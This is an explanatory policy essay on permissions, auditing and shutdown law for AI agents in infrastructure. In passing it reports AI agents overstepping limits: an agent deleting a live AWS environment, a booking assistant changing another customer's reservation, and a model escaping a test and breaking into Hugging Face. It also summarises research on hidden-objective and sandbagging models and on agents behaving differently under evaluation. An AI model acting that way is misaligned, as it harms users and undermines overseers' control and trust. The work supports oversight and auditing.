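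Cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, have issued detailed guidance on such permissions, which the American agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to limit each agent to the exact resources, operations and periods it needs, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, the second recommendation rules out an agent that operates switches and perhaps even one that schedules repairs, since a postponed repair could leave a hospital running on its generator. The guidance is not binding, and it illustrates the risks with hypothetical scenarios, which don't show how often things go wrong.

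In a minor real-world case in August, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this and the assistant could not undo it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which cited ABC News. A program acting for one customer should not be able to change another customer's booking.

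### Expiry, revocation and delegation

An agent proves its rights with a credential, such as a digital key. A key stolen at a random moment will still work, on average, for half its lifetime, which is six months for a one-year key and seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute key. The Five Eyes guidance recommends temporary keys that expire when the job is complete. These help less against an attacker who has taken over the agent, because the agent will keep requesting new ones. They also make the agent depend on the service that issues them. If a storm cuts off that service, the agent loses its access just when the company has the most repairs to schedule.

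Revocation means cancelling access before it expires, but it can take time to have an effect. Many services accept any unexpired key with a valid signature, without checking whether it has been cancelled. With a 15-minute key, an agent taking 30 actions a minute could take another 450 after the company had revoked its access. The guidance recommends checking every request with a central service instead. In one of its scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up, and an attacker uses them to reach account controls that should have required a fresh check each time. Central checks prevent this, but they delay every action and add another component that can fail. Someone also has to be responsible for using them. The NCSC advises organisations to decide before deployment who approves an agent's access and who can stop it, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

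Permissions also need rules for delegation, because agents pass work to other agents. The repair agent might ask a booking agent to find a crew, and the booking agent might contact a contractor's agent. Each should receive only

rights passed on = rights of the delegating agent ∩ rights the subtask needs

where ∩ means the rights that appear in both sets. The new permission should also expire no later than the one it came from. If the repair agent may change jobs until 6 p.m., the contractor's agent should not hold access until midnight.

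The guidance calls for expiry timers and recorded "grant chains" that show who gave which rights to whom, and it would bar agents from changing their own privileges. When the company cancels the repair agent's access, it can follow the chain and cancel any rights the agent passed on. Without a chain, the contractor's agent might keep moving crews for a repair agent that no longer has any rights.

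### The confused deputy

Someone with few access rights can sometimes get a program with more rights to act for them. The programmer Norman Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an article about ordinary software. A company's compiler, a program that translates code, could write to the folder that held the billing records because it kept usage statistics there. Users could not write to that folder, but they could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One of them gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills without checking whether the user had the right to change that file.

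The same thing could happen on the power network if the repair agent could operate switches. Suppose a contractor is allowed to submit fault reports but not to disconnect lines. The contractor reports that line 12 is sparking and needs disconnecting at once. The agent accepts the report and opens the switch. The command works because it came from the repair agent, and the log shows only that the agent did something it was allowed to do.

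The Five Eyes guidance describes a similar failure in a purchasing agent whose access nobody has reviewed since its launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. In another scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them.

One remedy is to check each request against the rights of whoever made it as well as the agent's own. The contractor cannot open the switch, so the agent cannot open it on the contractor's behalf. This works when a request has a clear author, but it fails when the agent finds an instruction in a document while working for someone more senior. A manager who asked only for today's schedule may well have the right to disconnect a line, so an instruction in the document to disconnect it could pass the check.

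Separating reading from writing helps with that case. The guidance suggests distinct roles for agents, including "Reader" and "Actuator". A reader agent could read the fault reports and pass on only a line number, a fault type and a severity from 1 to 5, so that the agent that changes the schedule never sees the contractor's text. The contractor could still lie about the severity, but a false 5 would only move a repair up the queue.

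### Amazon's coding agent

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report that an AI coding agent had caused an outage at AWS. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

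Amazon denies that AI caused the outage and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

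Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the outage whichever account is correct. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Both accounts describe an agent that could delete a live system because it had the permissions of an engineer who had too many. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage, but an engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment.

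A second reported outage is harder to assess. AWS employees told the Financial Times that it involved another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Fortune (2026) describes a similar disagreement over a later series of incidents. Internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says only one of them involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Outsiders cannot easily check these accounts because Amazon holds the logs and internal reviews.

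### What people may see of the agent

The power company's second set of permissions might look like this:

| Who | What they may see | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operators | The current schedule, requests and warnings | Pause the agent, refuse requests, edit the schedule |
| Auditors | All logs, and the model itself for some tests | Report findings |
| Accident investigators | Everything related to the accident, and a copy of the system | Rerun the copy |
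| Regulator | Regular statistics, and any log on request | Order the company to make changes |
| Approved researchers | Records with names replaced by codes, in a secure facility | Publish results |
| Public | The number, length and approximate location of power cuts, after a delay | Complain, or ask for more |

The chief executive is not in the table because running the company does not require reading raw logs. Least privilege applies to people too, and the AWS outage began with an engineer's excessive permissions.

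### What each level of access lets an auditor establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the main distinctions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can only give a model inputs and examine its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals. These include its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the values it computes on the way to an answer. An auditor can also retrain the model to see what it is capable of. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, training data and the company's own test results. For a system already in use, logs are another important source:

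| Access | What an auditor might establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Poorer districts wait longer for repairs | Why they wait, and whether the agent behaves differently during a test |
| Logs | The agent ranked one job too low after reading an out-of-date fault report | Whether the model has flaws that have not yet caused a problem |
| Model internals | The model tracks each district's income, although no rule mentions it | Whether this changes its decisions, until the auditor alters it and reruns the model |

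An auditor can use outputs to prove that a problem exists, but rarely to rule one out. If n random tests produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but the Five Eyes guidance warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

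*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) supports giving auditors deeper access. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. The sample is very small, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result does not show which mattered more.

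Access to a model's internals can also mislead auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had one team train models to underperform on purpose while another tried to identify them. Methods that relied on outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined internals were more promising but wrongly flagged honest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to show readers how much an audit could check. They range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

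### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

European law already gives some outsiders access to company data without letting the company choose them. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators may demand the data they need to check compliance, along with an explanation of how a platform's algorithms work. Vetted researchers may obtain non-public data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children. A wider group of researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, may use data that is public on the platform. Article 40 would not apply to a power network, but a law on infrastructure could copy these tiers.

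Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They apply to a national regulator, which sends approved requests to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative rather than simply refuse, and the regulator decides.

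Researchers could not use this procedure until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, almost three years after the law itself. That December the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Even when the procedure works well, it suits long studies better than a city's preparations for its next emergency.

### Where Waymo's cars stopped

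San Francisco had no comparable right to data after the December 2025 blackout. At a state hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled or when, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) voluntarily released the totals, including the 1,593 stoppages, but reserved its right to keep such figures confidential in future. It did not give the city the location or duration of each stop.

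SFMTA says it wants the data because the stops took place on public roads and affected essential services. It wants to compare the stops with emergency and transit routes, look for patterns such as a robotaxi depot too close to a critical facility, and use the results in disaster exercises. Without the durations, the city cannot tell whether the cars stood still for about 80 hours in total, at three minutes a stop, or about 1,060 hours, at 40 minutes a stop.

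Waymo replies that the raw count is misleading. The state wants to count only cars that cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says only an expert who reviews each stop can be sure the help was necessary. Some cars may have been waiting in ordinary traffic or reacting to other drivers. Waymo also opposes a general rule on which kinds of data are confidential. It calls such a rule unnecessary and time-consuming, and if the state adopts one, Waymo wants it to cover only future reports.

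Waymo's criticism of the count is fair, but it supports sharing the details more than withholding them, because location and duration would help distinguish a car waiting in traffic from one blocking an ambulance. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car, while the city says crews documented at least four. Matching times and places might resolve the disagreement.

The city also fears years of litigation, because ride-hailing companies have fought similar disclosures for more than a decade. In one case, the California Public Utilities Commission ordered the companies to publish trip data that the commission itself had found to be a trade secret, and Lyft challenged the order. The reports went back to 2021, but the companies were not due to start resubmitting them until September 2025, by which time the older data was of little use for planning an emergency response.

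In July 2026, after robotaxis stalled among the crowds at the Fourth of July fireworks, San Francisco's mayor asked the state to make companies share live operational data with the city, CBS News reported in *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed on 4 September, would extend an existing duty to publish a different kind of data: where, when and in what conditions driverless cars may operate. Tesla had objected that this information contains trade secrets, and the proposal keeps the underlying technical details private. It does not address the confidentiality of stoppage data.

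### Trade secrets, privacy and security

The case for secrecy depends on the data. A model's weights may have been very expensive to produce, and a competitor who copied them could use them immediately. There is much less reason to keep a stalled car's position secret, since anyone on the street could see it. A year of stoppage records might show a competitor where Waymo's software performs poorly, but one night's records would show much less. Companies also have reasons unrelated to competition for hiding data, as shown by the New York employers who kept poor bias audits private.

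Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing exact locations. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records. A stop outside a clinic at 10:40 p.m. might identify a passenger even without a name. Rounding the location to the nearest few blocks protects the passenger, but it hides whether the car was blocking a fire station or standing around the corner. It seems best to give the exact records to the city's emergency planners, under a duty of confidentiality, and the rounded ones to everyone else.

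For the power network, security matters more. A live list of lines awaiting repair would show a saboteur where one more failure would do the most damage. Most entries become harmless once the line is repaired, so the company could publish them a few months later, but it might still have to withhold records that show the same substation overloading every summer.

Each additional person with access also adds some risk. If 20 people have access and each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 18%. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can study a model's internals without receiving a copy, by running tests remotely on the company's computers or by working at a secure site. These arrangements make theft less likely, but the company still controls what the auditors examine. The auditors would need to confirm that they have been given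 the model in daily use, for instance by comparing a hash of its weights with the one in the operating logs.

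## How laws turn design requirements into duties

A company can adopt limits, backups, overrides and logs voluntarily. To make them compulsory, a legislature has to describe the duty in terms an inspector can check, and the wording determines whether the regulator or the company chooses the control.

### Requiring a component, a result or a process

Suppose AI controls a city's water pumps, and pressure above 8 bar can burst the mains. A law could try to prevent this in three ways:

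| What the law requires | Example | How an inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| A component | A cut-off, separate from the AI, that stops the pumps at 8 bar | Simulate high pressure and see whether the pumps stop |
| A result | Pressure must never stay above 8 bar for more than two seconds | Read the pressure records |
| A process | The operator must work out how the AI could damage the network, choose controls, test them and fix any that fail | Read the plan and test records, and see whether staff follow the plan |

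Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call these technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation.

A required component is the easiest thing to check, but it may be the wrong component. Stopping every pump at once can send a pressure surge through the pipes, so in some networks it would be better to slow the pumps gradually. A rule about results leaves that choice to the operator, but the inspector may learn of a breach only when a main bursts. Such a rule is also hard to apply to rare failures. If the law allowed the cut-off to fail no more than once in 1,000 times, the operator would need about 3,000 successful tests to show compliance, the same number as an auditor of an AI model. At one test a week, that would take 58 years.

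Coglianese and Lazer argue that the law can prescribe results if the government can measure them cheaply, and can prescribe one component for all companies if they work in similar ways with technology that changes slowly. If neither is true, requiring a process may work best, because each company knows its own operations better than the government does. But companies may not use that knowledge for the public's benefit, so the regulator still has to make sure that they plan seriously and carry out their plans.

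The main example is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Under rules issued in 1996, each meat or poultry plant must find the points in its production where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records. The government does not approve the plan beforehand, but its inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is weaker because it requires companies to plan how to use less of them but not to follow the plan. Under an AI law of that kind, the water company could plan a cut-off and never install it.

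Requiring a process seems to suit AI as a whole, because companies use it in very different ways, the technology changes quickly, and the worst accidents are too rare to measure. Within one industry, it is often practical to require a specific result or component instead. For example, Texas requires data centres to stay connected through a voltage dip, which is a result, and European trading rules require a kill function, which is a component.

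### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses all three approaches. Its main design duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in water, electricity or road traffic networks, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. An office's purchasing agent probably falls outside them. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it:

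| Article | Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Provider | Ex ante |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Provider | Ex ante |
| 15 | Make it accurate, robust and secure | Provider | Ex ante |
| 26 | Assign trained overseers, monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes a risk | Deployer | During operation |
| 19 and 26 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer | During operation, for use ex post |
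| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance after release | Provider | Ex post, but continuous |
| 73 | Report and investigate serious incidents | Provider | Ex post |

The logging duty is broad but vague. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events relevant to spotting risks, noticing substantial changes and monitoring the system in use. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The water company has no such list to follow, so it could log every alarm but leave out the sensor readings that led the AI to raise the pressure.

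Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and deployers have the same duty. Six months would have been long enough for the false police tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days. It may be too short for a fault that nobody notices for a year, although other laws can require companies to keep records longer.

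The European Commission's *Article 14* is more specific. It requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". That last phrase is valuable because a provider must decide what a safe state is in order to comply, and for the pumps, cutting the power might not be enough.

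But Article 14 sets no limit on how long the stop may take, and the provider has to enable all of this only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may help a little, but the bias can be strong even among experts, as it was for the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must supply overseers who have the necessary competence, training, support and authority. Giving overseers authority could prevent a delay like Knight Capital's. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Neither article explicitly requires the water company to keep staff who can run the pumps by hand after a suspension.

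A backup is optional too. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Under the article, redundancy may achieve this and "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The Act's explanatory text, in DATUREX's *Recital 75*, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens or it passes preset boundaries. Interrupting operation suits a lift better than a water supply, which usually has to keep running.

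An inspector can easily check whether a backup exists but would struggle to judge whether a system is as resilient as possible. In most cases, no independent body will check the system before release. Outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems among the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Providers of other high-risk systems, including those for infrastructure, assess themselves.

### Monitoring and incident reports

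Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use that data to evaluate whether the system still complies. This process could catch slow problems, such as the biased lending model or the gradual weakening of a company's safeguards.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time may send an incomplete report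 first. After reporting, the provider must investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authorities have seven days to act on a report.

These deadlines may apply to fewer infrastructure failures than they seem to. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the definition, disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. The 2025 AWS outage was serious, but engineers restored the service within 15 hours, so a similar outage caused by AI might not count unless it also injured someone or caused another listed harm. Many infrastructure companies also have to report incidents under the EU's cybersecurity law, NIS 2. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that under the Commission's draft guidance, such companies would report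 only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under their own industry's rules.

The deadlines also start when a company learns of an incident, so they would not have revealed the false police tip any sooner.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force six days before that date and postponed them. The design and deployment duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including infrastructure. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year after the original date given by the law firm Cooley.

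The main reasons the regulation gives for the delay are that the technical standards and guidance on how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. It concludes that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified. This argument is reasonable for a duty as vague as "as resilient as possible", which means little until a standard defines it. It is much less convincing for a stop function or for keeping logs, which companies could provide without a standard.

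The delay exempts more systems from the duties. A system already in use on the starting date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold or installed one unit before that date can keep selling the same model if the design is unchanged. A private water company could therefore install an AI pump controller in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Articles 12, 14 or 15. If the controller is intended for a public authority, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A provider that retrains its AI every few months could lose the exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change.

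The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger people or property. A program that schedules water pumps for the hours when electricity is cheap could therefore still be high-risk if an error might leave a hospital without water.

AI in machinery has moved from the AI Act to the machinery industry's own rules, and the Commission must add comparable safety requirements to those rules by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft already had separate rules, so the Act's stop-function requirement would not directly apply to a robotaxi like Cruise's.

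The postponement does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* treats them as having applied to AI in many regulated products since 2 August 2026. If that is right, the ex post duties have started up to two years before the design duties they are supposed to support. But the postponement does cover the rules that define a high-risk system, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor yet, and no design requirements to monitor it against.

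### The AI Kill Switch Act

A proposed US federal law deals more directly with shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. It will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless both houses pass it first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover only companies that operate a qualifying AI system or a product that contains one, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and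 then every year, so both dollar thresholds could change.

The thresholds exclude the water company and the hospital, which use AI but do not sell it. They also seem to exclude a developer that keeps its most powerful model for its own use, however dangerous it is. The computing-cost test could also give unexpected results because prices change. A model that took 40 million chip-hours to develop would qualify at $3 an hour, or $120 million in total, but not at $2 an hour, or $80 million. The bill does not specify whether to use the price at the time of development or today's price.

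Covered companies would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

These components are required, but each company could decide how to build them. The third would be the most useful in many emergencies, because it could stop one attacker without cutting off every hospital that uses the same model.

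The bill also describes more gradual measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary only has to "consider" requiring these measures and to consider the risk that they could disrupt critical infrastructure, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the graduated response as something the law would establish. Under that wording, Homeland Security could write a rule that requires an off switch but no backup, even for a model that helps run hospitals. The department would have 90 days to issue the binding rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might have to build the switch before learning what the government considers good practice.

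### Emergency orders under the bill

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by the AI that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no harm, so the Secretary could act before such losses occur. These include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

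That last definition is very broad. Read literally, it could cover a coding agent that cheats on a customer's test, and a company would have to report each such incident within 15 days of learning of it. But the definition excludes events during structured testing, so it is arguable whether the bill covers a model that escapes from a test, even though such an escape prompted the bill.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data recorded about its operation) as soon as practicable. Otherwise, an engineer who deletes a dangerous model in a hurry could also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The company would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The bill does not require warning before the shutdown, so a customer might learn of it when the service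 stops.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue. This sequence suits a fast-moving emergency, though a mistaken order could keep a service offline for days before anyone reviews it.

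Once the company confirms that it has complied, Homeland Security would have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. Combining a built-in control with a later check is sensible, but this check happens only after an order. The text does not require companies to test the switch regularly or demonstrate it to anyone. If the switch failed as often as the channel in the earlier water-pump example, at 0.02 failures a year, then after five years without testing it would have about a 10% chance of being broken when the government needed it.

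Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher fine would be about 15 times daily AI revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from AI, but only about 15% of it for one that earns $50 billion. If an order stopped most of the larger company's AI business, paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably deter a large company more than the fine. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days.

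### Measures in California, Montana, the UK and the White House

Other governments have chosen different combinations of shutdown powers and audits, and several of the most ambitious measures are not law:

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Create a framework for independent AI verifiers, and a register and standards for AI auditors | Law |
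| California's November recommendations | Would require independent testing and a demonstrated ability to shut down, and let the state order a shutdown | Proposal |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Requires a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls | Law |
| UK shutdown amendment | Would have added a measure on shutting down AI | Rejected by the government |
| White House accord | Six companies agree to hire outside auditors | Voluntary |

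On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published the recommendations, which came from a panel of four experts. CalMatters reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The company would therefore have the first chance to act, and it usually knows best what else a shutdown would affect. But if the state had to wait for a clear refusal, a company could delay the order by repeatedly promising to fix the problem.

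The panel also wants developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. That would fill the main gap in the federal bill if companies had to repeat the demonstration after major changes. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The federal bill would allow 15 days, while the EU allows two days for its most serious infrastructure incidents.

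The two auditor laws are already law, and Newsom has ordered state agencies to implement them faster. SB 813 sets up the framework for organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates the register of auditors who assess compliance with state law and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. Both laws help establish who is fit to audit, but a general duty for AI companies to submit to independent testing is still only a recommendation.

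At a state hearing in October, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described "soft pressure" on auditors to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The panel therefore recommends that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those who are not independent or expert enough, and consider assigning auditors itself. Assigning auditors would avoid one weakness of New York's hiring law, but the state would have to know enough about AI to choose well.

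Montana's legislature replaced a proposed shutdown duty with a duty to plan. Its Right to Compute Act (2025) mainly protects people's right to own and use computing resources, but it also covers critical infrastructure that AI controls. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version instead requires a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A careful water company would probably include a manual fallback in its policy anyway, but if a careless one left it out, an inspector would have to show that the policy was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that a switch is missing.

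The UK government rejected the shutdown amendment. A British regulator that wants to stop a dangerous AI system must therefore look for a power in the rules for a particular industry, such as finance or self-driving cars.

The White House has instead relied on voluntary commitments, which companies signed on 29 September 2026 in the Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Voluntary commitments can take effect much sooner than a law, and these will apply almost a year before the EU's first design duties. But breaking them is not illegal, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement that California's panel wants to reconsider. The minimum standards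 for internal controls, which the auditors should apply, are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

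## The practical limits of design mandates

Whoever writes the White House accord's minimum standards for internal controls will have to choose safeguards before anyone knows how the next AI systems will fail. German engineers had the same problem in the mid-2000s, when they wrote safety rules for small solar installations.

### Rules written too early

Europe's main grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. The German rules, which had nothing to do with AI, required small solar installations to switch off when the frequency passed 50.2 hertz. This was harmless while there were few of them. But the continental grid kept reserves for a sudden loss of at most 3,000 MW, and by 2011 German solar panels could supply several times that on a sunny day. A modest rise in frequency could have switched off enough power to cause a blackout.

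In 2012 the government ordered about 315,000 installations to be refitted, at an estimated cost of up to €175 million, or roughly €560 each. Under the newer rules, installations reduce their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. At 50.5 hertz they lose 12% of their output instead of all of it.

The two standard approaches to writing rules would not obviously have helped here. One is to require a result and let companies choose how to achieve it, and the other is to try a rule on a small scale first. Each installation did what its designers intended, and a trial on a few hundred roofs would have gone well, because the danger came from the installations' combined effect. Scheduled revision would have worked better, especially if the schedule depended on growth rather than dates. Germany's solar capacity passed 3,000 MW in about 2007, so a duty to review the rule at that point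 would have started the work five years earlier, with far fewer roofs to visit. A rule for purchasing agents could have a similar trigger, such as a review once agents make 5% of a country's business payments.

Human approval of every action is probably the AI safeguard most likely to become impractical. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that existing financial rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that relying on a person to check everything these agents do is unlikely to be realistic. Trials can at least give regulators early evidence about the alternatives. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that applications to the AI testing programmes of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rose by about half in a year and include several pilots of payments by agents.

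Leaving the details for later also causes problems. Missing standards, for example, contributed to the delay of the EU's AI duties. The Collingridge dilemma applies to safeguards as well as to the technology they control, because a rule is easiest to change before hundreds of thousands of machines depend on it.

### When every part complies and the whole does not

The German installations all complied with the rule and would have failed together. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) uses a small counterexample to prove that the same can happen in lending.

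Suppose a lending program estimates each applicant's creditworthiness and then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

It approves anyone who scores at least 0.4. Ten applicants with long credit histories have estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Ten applicants with short histories have exactly the same estimates, but the bank has less data about them, so their uncertainty is 0.65 instead of 0.30. (These two values come from the paper's simulation, and the other numbers are illustrative.)

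| Caution | Long histories approved | Short histories approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 points |
| 0.6 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 20 points |
| 1.0 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 40 points |

The program always passes its local check, which confirms that any two applicants with the same score receive the same decision. If the bank has also promised to keep approval rates within five points of each other, it breaks that promise in every row.

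This example proves that passing local checks does not guarantee an acceptable overall result. But it needs only one program, so the failure comes more from checking the wrong thing than from how the parts interact. Comparing approval rates would have revealed the gap. The paper acknowledges this and describes its lending case as mainly a matter of shared signals and unequal data.

The simulation adds a shared signal about losses across the whole portfolio, which made 200 lending programs more cautious. Over 400 steps, the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, eight times the chosen limit, though no local check failed. The proposed remedy, a set of controls called ARIA, monitors the whole group of programs and reduces the authority of some when the gap grows too wide. It held the gap at 5.2 points.

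That result shows little about how ARIA would work in a bank. The simulated controls had immediate access to the true gap, whereas a real bank's data would have delays and errors. The programs were formulas, not language models, and nobody measured how much legitimate business the controls would have stopped. In a second simulation, ARIA's monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that checked only for prohibited actions. However, the researchers had designed the drift to appear first among harmless actions, which is the pattern their monitor checks for. They have yet to test it against simpler methods of detecting drift, or on real agents. All three work at an AI laboratory of the bank Santander, and they acknowledge that an institution evaluating its own controls has an incentive to find that they work.

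ARIA would cover only one institution. Several institutions can each stay within their own limits and still cause a crash together, as can brokers whose orders each pass their own checks. No institution can predict this from its own records, so someone has to test the market as a whole.

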